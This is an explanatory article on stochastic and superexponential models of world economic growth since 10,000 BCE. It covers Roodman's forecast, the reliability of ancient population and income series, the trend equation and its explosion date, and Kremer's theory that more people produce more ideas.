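# Stochastic models of long-run world economic growth and accelerating trends

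## The question these models try to answer

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, puts it at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, when perhaps four million people lived close to subsistence, and at $73.6 trillion in 2019. Both figures are in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for inflation and for differences in price levels between countries. World output took thousands of years to double in prehistory, but it doubled between 2000 and 2019. Stochastic models of long-run growth describe this whole record with one equation and random shocks, and researchers run the equation forward to see what it implies for the coming decades.

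Income per person in the United States, however, has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, without lasting acceleration. A forecaster who relies on the American record would expect growth to continue at about that rate, while one who relies on data going back to 10,000 BCE would expect the growth rate to rise again, perhaps by a great deal.

### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the proportional change in a quantity per year. If output rises from $100 billion to $103 billion in a year, its growth rate is 3%. The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at a given rate. At 3% that is about 23 years, at 1% about 70, and at 0.1% about 700. For low rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives approximately the doubling time in years.

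Growth is exponential when its percentage rate stays constant, which also keeps the doubling time constant. An economy of $100 billion growing at 3% a year reaches $200 billion after about 23 years, $400 billion after 47 and $800 billion after 70. The yearly gain in dollars keeps rising. Exponential growth can be slow, and an economy that grows by 0.01% every year forever is growing exponentially, although in everyday speech "exponential" often means "very fast".

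In superexponential growth, the growth rate rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before, starting with 70 years, then 35, then 17½. Average growth rises from about 1% a year to 2%, then 4%. The doubling times never add up to more than 140 years, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which modellers call the explosion date. This date is a property of the curve, and nobody in this literature expects the economy to become infinite.

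The growth rates and doubling times below follow from Roodman's output series.

| Period | GWP at start and end (billion 1990 $) | Average growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 1.6 to 2.0 | 0.005% | 15,000 years |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 2.0 to 22 | 0.06% | 1,200 years |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 22 to 78 | 0.13% | 550 years |
| 1–1000 CE | 78 to 120 | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
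| 1000–1500 | 120 to 274 | 0.17% | 420 years |
| 1500–1820 | 274 to 741 | 0.31% | 220 years |
| 1820–1913 | 741 to 2,767 | 1.4% | 49 years |
| 1913–1950 | 2,767 to 5,318 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950–1973 | 5,318 to 16,009 | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 1973–2000 | 16,009 to 36,806 | 3.1% | 22 years |
| 2000–2019 | 36,806 to 73,640 | 3.7% | 19 years |

No constant growth rate comes close to describing this. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses an older series by the economist Brad DeLong reaching back a million years, finds growth rates that differ by five orders of magnitude. But growth has not accelerated smoothly. Output grew more slowly in the first millennium CE than in the thousand years before it, and the fastest stretch in the table ended in 1973. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* finds much the same pattern in DeLong's figures. Starting from the year 0, successive doublings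 of output took 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The last of these ended in 1975, and the next doubling took 20 years.

World economic growth accelerated over a very long period, but it has not accelerated in the last half century of the record. The models' users disagree in large part about whether this is a pause or a permanent change. Earlier lulls lasted far longer and ended, but the recent figures are by far the best measured in the series, while the ancient ones are partly guesswork.

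The two opening facts can both be true also because they concern different quantities. World output is population times income per person, so for small changes its growth rate is roughly the sum of their growth rates. In Roodman's series, population rose about 150-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1700, from 4 million to 603 million, while yearly income per person rose only from $400 to $658. For most of history, then, the acceleration in output was mostly an acceleration in population. Between 1700 and 2019, however, income per person grew about 15-fold, slightly more than population, which grew about 13-fold.

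The American figure of 1.7% covers income per person only. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, so growth in total output has slowed even though growth in income per person has been steady. With income per person growing at a constant 1.7%, total output growth would have fallen from about 4.6% a year to about 2.4%.

### The inside view and the outside view

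Roodman, who did this work at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, frames the forecasting problem with a distinction from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An inside view is a forecast based on the details of the case. An outside view leaves out most of those details and relies on base rates, which are how often various outcomes have occurred in the past. Someone planning to renovate a kitchen takes the inside view by adding up the days each task should need, and the outside view by finding out how long other people's kitchens took. Kahneman and Tversky found that people forecast more accurately when they supplement the inside view with the outside view.

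Roodman describes the reasonable inside view of the world economy as convergence to growth of 2.5% a year or less. Even in the high variant of the United Nations' 2019 projections, population growth slows from about 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. Income per person in the richest countries grows at roughly the American rate of 1.7%. Other countries have grown faster, but largely by adopting existing technology, and this catch-up growth fades as a country nears the frontier, as it did in Japan. Adding 0.7% and 1.7% gives 2.4%. Such growth would be of a familiar kind and slower than today's, but it would still transform the world. At 2.5% a year, output would double every 28 years and reach about seven times its 2019 level by 2100.

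The outside view forecasts growth from the entire record since 10,000 BCE, based on how the growth rate has tended to change as output has grown. The rate has tended to rise, which suggests further acceleration. In Roodman's preferred version, the median simulated path reaches infinity in 2047.

Roodman hopes that comparing the two forecasts will expose unexamined assumptions in each, and he does not propose to replace the first with the second. One assumption of the inside view is that growth will stay steady, which economists expect largely because they have observed it for two centuries in the leading economies. Roodman argues that standard theory explains acceleration more easily than constancy, because a model in which output feeds back into all of its own inputs, including technology, will almost never settle at a constant positive rate. If he is right, the two centuries of steady growth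 need explaining at least as much as the twelve millennia of acceleration.

The outside view is hard to apply to world history because, unlike with kitchen renovations, there is only one case, so a forecaster has to decide what to count as comparable. If history is one continuous speed-up, the base rate is the typical rise in the growth rate for a given rise in output. If it is a few long eras with abrupt transitions, the sample is only two or three transitions, from which a forecaster can learn little. Commenting on Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020), a sceptical review of the evidence for continuous acceleration, Roodman conceded that both readings are arguably outside views and advised against relying heavily on the distinction. AI Impacts leaves open how much weight to give the long acceleration against the recent steadiness.

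The gap between the two forecasts remains. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares published scenarios for the next few decades that range from growth close to the historical trend to growth of 30% a year, and also include human extinction.

### Why add randomness

The simplest way to take the outside view is to draw a smooth curve through the data and extend it. A stochastic trend model combines a rule for average growth, which depends on the current size of the economy, with a random shock at every moment. The shocks represent whatever the rule leaves out, such as epidemics, wars, bad harvests and lucky inventions.

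Shocks matter more here than in a model of exponential growth, because the growth rate depends on the economy's size. A lucky century leaves a larger economy, which then grows faster, so the original luck compounds. Roodman gives the example of an epidemic or a climate shock that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language companion to the technical paper, presents twenty simulated histories that all start from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and follow the same fitted equation. One explodes by 3000 BCE, while others have still not done so by 5000 CE. If the model is even roughly right, the timing of the industrial take-off depended a good deal on chance.

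Stochastic models are useful partly because they yield probabilities. Thousands of simulated paths can be used to estimate the chance that output passes a given level by a given year. A deterministic curve gives only a single figure for output in 2050 and a single explosion date, with no measure of how far off either might be.

The other reason is that a model with explicit shocks can be tested against data. In his exchange with Garfinkel, Roodman imagines someone who claims that population follows the outline of the Manhattan skyline, plus an error term. Formally, the claim fits any data perfectly, since the error term absorbs every discrepancy. It becomes testable only when the modeller specifies how the errors behave, such as how large they typically are and whether each is independent of the last. A long run of errors in the same direction then counts against the model. Much of the earlier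 work on very long-run growth did not specify how errors behave, so it is hard to say in what sense one of its curves fits better than another.

The probabilities from Roodman's simulations account for random historical events and for uncertainty in the estimated parameters, but not for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form. A forecast of "near certainty" from such a model therefore means near certainty if the equation holds. The overall probability also depends on whether it does hold, which is much harder to judge precisely.

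### The line of work, and the order of the steps

The literature is short. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted an accelerating curve to about two thousand years of world population and extended it until it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. According to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs 2026), they picked that day because it was von Foerster's birthday. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) proposed an economic mechanism: more people means more potential inventors. He also found that population growth had been roughly proportional to population over most of the past million years. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998, revised 2000) modelled output rather than population, as a succession of exponential eras (hunting, farming, industry),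 with a possible next era in which output would double in weeks.

In 2020, Roodman returned to a single accelerating trend and built shocks into the model from the start. The replies have mostly questioned whether there is a single trend. Garfinkel doubted that the pre-industrial data are good enough to show steady acceleration, and thought a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution was at least as plausible. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* discussed Hanson's alternative and whether an even faster era could follow the present one. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO₂ Emissions* (2025) fitted a superexponential curve to population from 10,000 BCE to 1700 and found that, if the same curve had continued, about 0.8 billion people would be alive today, a tenth of the actual number.

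Anyone who builds a model of this kind follows roughly the same steps. The modeller first assembles a series for world output, which for most of the period means combining guesses about population with guesses about income. The modeller then chooses a trend equation, which determines how growth may depend on the size of the economy, and describes the shocks. Estimating the parameters is difficult because the first two observations are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine. The modeller can then run the fitted model forward from the present to produce a forecast, and from earlier dates to check its predictions against what happened next. The last step is to consider rival models, in which fast or slow growth tends to persist or history is divided into several eras, and economic theories that try to explain why growth took off.

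## Building a series of world output over twelve thousand years

For most of the last twelve thousand years, nobody measured economic output or counted the population. Modern censuses began in the late eighteenth century and became common only in the nineteenth. For earlier dates, modellers calculate world output by multiplying estimated population by estimated average income. Roodman's main series starts in 10,000 BCE with an output of $1.6 billion, based on four million people with an average income of $400 a year.

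| Year | Population (millions) | Income per person (1990 $) | GWP (billion 1990 $) | Origin of the income figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 | Assumed subsistence level |
| 5000 BCE | 5 | 404 | 2.0 | Interpolation |
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 444 | 22.2 | Interpolation |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78.4 | Maddison |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 | Maddison |
| 1300 | 360 | 551 | 198 | Interpolation |
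| 1400 | 350 | 541 | 190 | Interpolation |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 | Maddison, with revisions |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 | Maddison, with revisions |
| 1950 | 2,528 | 2,104 | 5,318 | Maddison, with revisions |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 | Maddison, extended with IMF growth rates |

Early growth in output was mostly growth in population, so the ancient part of the series is close to a population series in different units, and any error in the population estimates carries over directly to the output estimates.

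### Population

For the deep past, Roodman uses three figures that Edward Deevey published in *Scientific American* in 1960: 125,000 humans in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. Such figures come from multiplying an inhabited area by a guessed density. For 300,000 BCE, Deevey multiplied 85 million square kilometres by 0.012 people per square kilometre.

Hanson called Deevey's figures "forty year old speculations" and preferred newer ones. Roodman checked the newer ones and was not persuaded they were better. One came from genetic evidence of a population bottleneck, which covers only our ancestors and gives little indication of how many other people were alive. Another, by Kenneth Weiss, put the population at half a million, but multiplying the area and density in his paper gives 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper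 contained a mistake. Roodman kept Deevey's figures because he found nothing clearly better, but his preferred estimates leave out everything before 10,000 BCE.

The population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1400 CE come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), which covers more dates before the Common Era than other sources do. The figures for 1500 to 2010 come from Angus Maddison, an economist who spent much of his career estimating historical national incomes, and those after 2010 come from the United Nations.

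Physical evidence cannot yet replace this sort of source. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (Newberry, 2023) reviews the options. Researchers can infer past population sizes from the ages of mutations in today's gene pool, but the method is too crude for world totals. They can also count bones, pots and tools, assuming that larger populations leave more of them, but some deposits vanish with time, and the amount left also depends on how people live. That leaves what Newberry calls "educated guess-work". The best estimates of this kind add up regional figures from specialists, while the worst resemble McEvedy and Jones's figure for the time before 10,000 BCE, which they based partly on the density of present-day gorillas.

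### The atlas behind the early figures

McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers, and he and Jones were open about their methods. "We haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky," they wrote. "Well, not often." In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Guinnane (2021) examined how they arrived at the book's numbers. For Burma, McEvedy and Jones cite a 1783 count of houses and colonial censuses from 1871 onward, yet they give populations back to 400 BCE. They also give figures for Germany before the late Middle Ages, although they remark that there are almost no data for that period.

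Guinnane infers several of McEvedy and Jones's habits from their entries. They often started from the first census and worked backward. Where they knew nothing about a country, they gave it the population growth of a country they thought similar, so Afghanistan has exactly half of Iran's population in every year before 1900. They liked round numbers, and in 35% of their countries the population doubles between the years 1 and 1000. They also used the kind of economy they believed a place had to estimate how many people it could feed. Population figures estimated this way already contain assumptions about the economy before they are multiplied by income per person to build an output series.

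McEvedy and Jones expected population to grow at a constant rate until late medieval times, which is the most awkward feature of their work for a growth modeller. They defended their total for the year 1 partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone accepted. Anyone who uses that total to infer the curve that population followed is therefore partly recovering their opinion.

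The apparent acceleration in population growth depends heavily on the estimate for the year 1. In Roodman's figures, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, and then by 0.064% a year until 1500. If the true population in the year 1 were one and a half times as large, at 252 million, the two rates would be 0.041% and 0.037%, and the acceleration would disappear. A reader commenting on Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity* raised this problem and thought the real error could easily be larger. The figures before 400 BCE are no more reliable. Garfinkel traced the ones in Kremer's paper, which came from the same atlas, to a single speculative paragraph in a book decades older than the paper.

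Better sources give different growth rates where they exist. The atlas implies that the population of England and Wales grew by 0.26% a year between 1650 and 1700. The demographers Tony Wrigley and Roger Schofield, who worked back from the 1841 census with estimates of births, deaths and migration, found a slight decline. McEvedy and Jones missed half a century of stagnation in one of the world's best-documented countries, so there is little reason to trust their growth rates for ancient Asia.

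Guinnane mainly criticizes research that compares countries, and some of his objections matter less for a world total. An error for Burma barely changes the world figure, and unrelated errors in different countries partly cancel. Errors from shared assumptions do not cancel, however, and a preference for steady growth shapes estimates throughout the atlas. Guinnane concludes that statistical results based on the atlas are unreliable, but he offers no corrected world series. His critique therefore makes Roodman's early figures more uncertain without giving a reason to raise or lower them. Figures for the years after 1500 have the best prospects for improvement, because historians have already produced better numbers for many countries.

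### Income per person

Maddison estimated average world income for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820, and at shorter intervals after that. Roodman uses these estimates as anchors, along with revisions for Western Europe from *The Maddison Project* (Bolt and van Zanden 2014), the first product of a collaboration that continues Maddison's work. With these revisions, Roodman's figure for 1500 is $625, compared with Maddison's $566, which raises world output in that year from about $248 billion to $274 billion. For 10,000 BCE and earlier, Roodman assumes $400, Maddison's estimate of bare subsistence.

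The population series has many more dates than this. Of the 22 dates from 10,000 BCE to 1500, only four have an income figure of their own, and one of those is the subsistence assumption. Roodman fills in the other eighteen by assuming that, between two anchors, the logarithm of income moved in proportion to the logarithm of population. A given percentage rise in population then always goes with the same percentage change in income. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE the rule works out as

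income = $400 × (population in millions ÷ 4)^0.041

With 50 million people in 1000 BCE, this gives $444.

Roodman justifies the rule on the grounds that population and income have risen together over the long term. That holds over the whole period, but the exponent changes a great deal from one pair of anchors to the next. An extra 1% of people goes with 0.04% more income before the year 1, 0.07% less between 1 and 1000, and 0.64% more between 1000 and 1500. The exponent is negative in the middle period because Maddison's income estimate falls from $467 to $453 while population grows. The rule only interpolates between anchors, so its results for any given century depend on the anchors used.

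The interpolation rule goes wrong after the Black Death because it ties income to population. World population falls from 360 to 350 million between 1300 and 1400, so average income falls too, from $551 to $541. But historians think that average income in Europe rose after the plague killed a large share of the workforce, because the survivors had more land each and could demand higher wages. Roodman acknowledges the problem. His separate series for France, which for this period rests on wages and prices in records such as those for work on Chartres Cathedral, has income per person rising by 26% over the same century.

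The error in total output is modest. Had world income per person stayed at $551, output in 1400 would have been $193 billion instead of $190 billion. Even if everyone had gained as much as the French, which is most unlikely, it would have been about $243 billion. The error in the shocks is more worrying than the error in the level. In a real epidemic, higher income per survivor offsets part of the loss of people. The rule instead lowers income per person when population falls, so the series exaggerates how far a plague sets output back.

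### De Long's method, and the problem of new goods

Before Roodman, the usual source for very early output was Brad DeLong's 1998 series. DeLong also multiplied population by income per person, but he estimated early incomes from a Malthusian argument. If food limits population, better-fed people have more surviving children, so fast population growth is a sign of high income. DeLong found that from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. He then applied this slope to Kremer's population growth rates, which go back a million years. Under this method, estimated income per person is about $70 higher in a century when population grew by 0.10% a year than in one when it grew by 0.04%.

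Roodman's main objection is that DeLong measured the relationship in the wrong era. In the nineteenth century, the world was escaping the Malthusian trap, and industry was raising incomes and populations together. There is no strong reason to expect the same slope before that escape, when higher incomes soon led to larger populations. Roodman also reconstructed the calculation and found questionable choices that DeLong had not documented. Some of the data points in the regression were themselves filled in, and the smoothing of early growth rates ignored differences in interval length, even between intervals of thirteen and about two hundred years.

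Maddison later published estimates for dates that DeLong had already filled in, which allowed a rough test of DeLong's method. Maddison's estimates show income falling from $467 in the year 1 to $453 in 1000, then climbing to $566 by 1500. DeLong's method gives a large rise in the first thousand years, from $404 to $494, and then almost no growth, reaching $512 by 1500. Maddison's early numbers are partly guesses, so the test only compares one set of estimates with another, but the mismatch still counts against the idea that population growth is a reliable guide to income.

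Unlike Roodman, Newberry prefers one version of DeLong's series, because the modern Maddison data start only in the year 1 and their regional figures do not add up cleanly to a world total. Roodman avoids the first problem by assuming subsistence income in 10,000 BCE, which is cruder than DeLong's method but transparent. He avoids the second by using Maddison's own world totals.

Newberry prefers the version DeLong labelled "ex-Nordhaus", which AI Impacts also used. The label refers to the economist William Nordhaus's 1997 argument that standard statistics badly understate growth. Statisticians compare output in two years by valuing both at the same prices. This works for wheat but not for antibiotics or telephones, which nobody could buy at any price in 1800. The statistics therefore omit most of the gain from new and better goods.

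To account for better and more varied goods, DeLong made a rough correction that added an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000. This adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to the roughly 2.2% annual growth in Roodman's series. Roodman omits the correction because, he argues, goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800, and he has no way to quantify those gains. A correction that begins in 1800 would assign all the improvement to the industrial era and make the take-off look more abrupt. Without any correction, however, his series understates growth by an unknown amount in every period. If the hidden gains were larger after 1800, which seems likely, the true acceleration was stronger than his figures imply.

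### Agreement, error bands and filled-in points

Published estimates of early world population rarely differ by more than 30% where they cover the same dates. But Roodman warns that this consensus arose as authors copied, adjusted and extended one another's work, so the estimates may not be independent. Kremer used McEvedy and Jones. Maddison used them to fill gaps after 1500 and drew on them extensively for earlier dates, although he altered 23% of their country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500. McEvedy and Jones in turn relied on estimates from the 1940s, according to Newberry, and chose world totals in line with those of their predecessors. Another often-cited author, Jean-Noël Biraben, explained that he had collected published figures, drawn a curve through them and extended it into the past.

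The History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE) is related to these series, but it includes error ranges. *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017) describes this version, which was built to help climate modellers reconstruct past land use. Most of its population figures before 1950 come from McEvedy and Jones, Maddison and one other compilation. The next table applies HYDE's error ranges to Roodman's population figures.

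| Year | HYDE error band | Roodman's population figure | Implied range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | ±100% | 4 million | 0 to 8 million |
| 1 CE | ±75% | 168 million | 42 to 294 million |
| 1700 | ±25% | 603 million | 452 to 754 million |
| 1900 | ±5% | 1,563 million | 1,485 to 1,641 million |

A band of ±75% for the year 1 reflects the uncertainty far better than the 30% by which authors disagree. The bands are themselves rough judgements. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues do not give the probability that the true value lies inside them, and the percentages follow a straight line between the stated dates. The bands also cover only population, so errors in income add further uncertainty. Roodman uses the bands to give early observations less weight when he fits the model.

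He does not use HYDE's population figures, for two reasons. He sees no sign of new information in them for pre-modern times, and HYDE fills the gaps between older estimates to obtain evenly spaced dates for every part of the world. This helps climate modellers, who need a value for every place and period, but it harms the fitting of a growth model. Suppose there are two real estimates a thousand years apart and a researcher adds nine points along a smooth curve between them. Statistical software treats these as eleven observations in excellent agreement, so the steady growth and precise growth rate it calculates are products of the added curve.

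Roodman's own series has a milder form of the same problem. His interpolated incomes add no evidence about the economy beyond what the population figures and the anchors already contain. The population figures are also less independent than they look. The atlas gives 190 million people in 200, 400 and 500 CE, so output is $88.0 billion on all three dates. That could reflect three centuries of stagnation or just rounding. McEvedy and Jones rounded figures above 100 million to the nearest 5 million, which can hide a century of growth in a slow-growing world.

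### What the latest Maddison release changes

Maddison died in 2010, and other economic historians have kept revising his estimates. The latest release, Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2024), covers 169 countries up to 2022. Most of the changes concern how to compare countries. Economists use price levels in one benchmark year to put countries' incomes on a common scale, then project each country's income backward using its own growth record. A different benchmark year can therefore make a country look richer or poorer centuries earlier, without any new historical evidence about it.

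An earlier release, described in the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2018* (2018), switched to using several benchmarks at once, which changed the results substantially. In *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*, Bolt and van Zanden (2024) compared the alternatives and went back to the 1990 benchmark, but used 2011 prices for the period after 1990 and added a comparison of the United States and Britain in 1909. Roodman's French series comes from the 2018 release, while his world series keeps Maddison's 1990 prices.

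This makes little difference to the modern end of a world series. The centre's news release, *The Maddison Project* (2024), reports that average world income rose 1,271% between 1820 and 2020, while Roodman's older figures give 1,257% between 1820 and 2019. The release also includes income series for 13 countries that start centuries before the Industrial Revolution, from which the centre concludes that the world economy began to accelerate only after 1820. Roodman's figures fit that conclusion for income per person, which grew by 0.04% a year between 1500 and 1820. But total output was already growing faster than in the Middle Ages because population was.

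The new release has figures for some individual countries as far back as the year 1, but its regional estimates begin in 1820, as Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* explains. It therefore doesn't change the world estimates for ancient and medieval times. To extend the world series further back, Our World in Data's *Global average GDP per capita over the long run* (2025) still joins the 2023 release to the last database Maddison himself produced. His few early estimates remain the standard basis for world income before 1820, sixteen years after his death.

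### Why regions cannot serve as separate tests

World history provides only one path of output, which is too little data to judge a model with random shocks well. One remedy would be to treat the continents as separate cases. Before about 1500, Eurasia, the Americas and sub-Saharan Africa had little or no contact with one another, so each was something like an independent run of the same experiment. If the same equation described all of them, that would be evidence for it.

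Roodman considered modeling regions separately but decided that the data could not support it. Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that a fit to Eurasia alone gives nearly the same answer as a fit to the world. For the Americas before European contact, McEvedy and Jones give figures for only seven dates: four in 5000 BCE or earlier, then 1, 1000 and 1500 CE. The data for Africa without its Eurasian connections are no better.

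Population levels are also disputed. Guinnane reports that early twentieth-century estimates of the population north of Mexico City before Europeans arrived ranged from 1.2 to 18 million, and later estimates still range from 1.2 to 6.1 million. For most of Africa, the evidence that McEvedy and Jones cite goes back to the seventeenth century at the earliest, and they used their judgement to fill in the sixteen centuries before it. A model fitted to those numbers would mostly reflect their assumptions in the 1970s about how African populations had grown.

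## Choosing the trend equation

Once a modeller has a series for output, the next choice is a rule that links growth to the size of the economy. Most of this literature uses some version of

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where y is output, dy/dt is its increase per year, and s and B are constants. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. The exponent B is the scale effect. With B = 1, an economy that is four times as large grows four times as fast in percentage terms. With B = 0.5, it grows twice as fast. The constant s sets the growth rate at a given size.

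### Solving the equation

Moving every y to the left-hand side gives y^(−1−B) dy = s dt. Integrating from a starting date at which output is y₀ then gives, for any B other than zero,

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

If B is positive, y^(−B) is one divided by a power of output, and it falls by the same amount every year. It therefore reaches zero after a finite time, and output becomes infinite. Setting the right-hand side to zero shows that this happens y₀^(−B)/(s·B) years after the start.

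If B is zero, the growth rate is s at every size, and output follows the ordinary exponential curve y₀·e^(s·t).

If B is negative, the growth rate falls as the economy expands. Output still grows without limit, but only as a power of time, linearly when B = −1 and roughly with the square of time when B = −0.5.

The formula for the explosion date becomes much simpler in terms of the starting growth rate, g. Since g equals s·y₀^B, the term y₀^(−B)/s is just 1/g, and the time left is

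1/(B·g) years

An economy that initially grows at 3% a year reaches infinity after 33 years if B = 1 and after 67 years if B = 0.5, regardless of its size or the units used to measure it. The following figures show such an economy starting at 100.

| Scale effect B | After 20 years | After 30 years | After 60 years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 169 | 210 | 361 | Never |
| 0 | 182 | 246 | 605 | Never |
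| 0.5 | 204 | 331 | 10,000 | 67 years |
| 1 | 250 | 1,000 | Already infinite | 33 years |

After twenty years, the output projected with B = 0 differs from that projected with B = 0.5 by only 12%, which ordinary booms and slumps could easily hide. Modellers therefore can't learn much about B from a few decades of data, so they use records in which output changes by several orders of magnitude.

In the rule, g is the growth rate on the curve, which can differ from the measured rate. With Roodman's preferred estimate of B = 0.55 and growth of 3%, the explosion would be about 61 years away. His median date of 2047 is only 28 years after the last observation. Leaving shocks aside, that implies growth of about 6.5%, so the fitted equation's growth rate for an economy of 2019's size is roughly twice the actual rate.

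The solution also explains a graph common in this literature. When B is positive, output is proportional to the time left before the explosion raised to the power −1/B, so plotting output against time left on logarithmic scales produces a straight line. Roodman plots world output this way, counting years back from 2050, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear only as "gentle undulations". The graph is less conclusive than it looks, because a modeller can straighten the line by choosing a suitable end date. The time axis also gives the 69 years from 1950 to 2019 two-thirds as much room as the ten thousand years before 1 CE.

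### Cooperation as a reason for acceleration

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot arrived at the equation in 1960 by asking how the members of a population affect one another. Under exponential growth, they need not affect one another. If two villages each grow by 1% a year, their combined population also grows by 1% a year. In many animal populations, crowding increases competition for food, so the growth rate falls as numbers rise and the population levels off.

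People can communicate, however, and von Foerster and his colleagues argued that a population able to form coalitions resembles a single player in a game against nature, and that larger coalitions may be more effective. They modeled this by making the growth rate increase as a power of population, which gives the equation above with population in place of output.

When von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population, B came out almost exactly one. Their predicted date for a population explosion has passed without one, and Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, calls the date tongue-in-cheek after discussing the paper with von Foerster. The coalition argument is a reason to expect a positive B, but it doesn't suggest a particular value or explain how cooperation leads to more people.

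### More people, more ideas

Kremer filled this gap with an economic argument. Inventing an idea takes the same resources however many people use it, so a larger population can support more invention without each person having to do more. Kremer combined this with Malthus's claim that population grows until income falls back to subsistence.

Suppose output is A·P^α, where A is the level of technology, P is population, and land is fixed. The exponent α is below one because each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the last. Income per person is A·P^(α−1). If population always adjusts to keep income at subsistence, P must be proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With α at two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

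Kremer then assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. Technology therefore grows at the rate r·P, where r is research productivity per person. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is r·P/(1−α). This rate is proportional to population, so B = 1.

The exact value of B depends on the assumption that each invention improves technology by a fixed percentage. If each invention instead adds a fixed amount, later inventions are proportionally smaller, and the same algebra gives B = 2/3. Adding capital to the model, with land earning 10% of output, raises B to 0.9. Growth therefore still accelerates under fairly pessimistic assumptions about research, provided that better technology leads to more people.

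In a simple regression on Kremer's million-year population series, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth, and predicted growth was close to zero at zero population, as the theory requires. Kremer's direct estimate of the exponent, using data up to 1960, was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112.

That regression gives longer intervals more weight. Without the weights, the exponent is 0.91. Adding the 1970s and 1980s, when population growth had begun to slow, gives 1.03 with the weights and 1.43 without. Kremer advised readers to take these estimates "with a grain of salt", and they vary much more than the standard errors suggest. All four are far from zero, but they can't show whether B is exactly one.

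Kremer considered whether the compilers of the population atlas had built a theory like his into their figures. He thought their discussion, if anything, suggested a different theory, in which population rises after a major technological change and then levels off until the next. He added that filling any gaps with constant exponential growth would hide acceleration and so work against his theory. This is a good defence of the interpolated figures, but it doesn't help if the compilers misjudged an estimate they interpolated from, such as the population in the year 1.

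A correlation between population and its growth rate could also arise if technology accelerated on its own and population followed. Kremer calculated that, to reproduce the historical pattern without any effect of population on invention, technology's growth rate would have to rise with roughly the cube of its level. Doubling the level of technology would then make it grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate rose nowhere near eightfold.

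### Regions cut off after the Ice Age

Kremer used prehistory as a more direct test. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If these places began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more potential inventors, so by 1500 they should have had better technology and more people per square kilometre.

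Regional records are too sparse to estimate a separate equation for each region, but this test requires only the outcome around 1500. Kremer also ran his equation forward from 10,000 BCE, choosing research productivity so that the result matched the Old World's population density.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Kremer's calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
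| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by area. The Americas had cities, agriculture and elaborate calendars, while the Australians were hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land, died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut it off.

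Kremer calculated that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the four regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, or one time in 120 with Flinders Island included. This is moderate evidence at best. Large landmasses also tend to have more plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if population had no effect on invention. The calculated densities are about right for Australia and Tasmania but too low by a factor of six for the Americas. Matching the Old World also required a higher research productivity than the world population data imply. Kremer suggested that part of the mismatch could come from differences in land quality, underestimates of early population, and counting sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World despite very little contact across the Sahara.

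The losses on the small islands also suggest that the basic equation is incomplete, because it never lets technology decline. Kremer noted that if technology could decay, some paths would lead to extinction, although he thought these mattered little for the world as a whole.

### Acceleration without infinity

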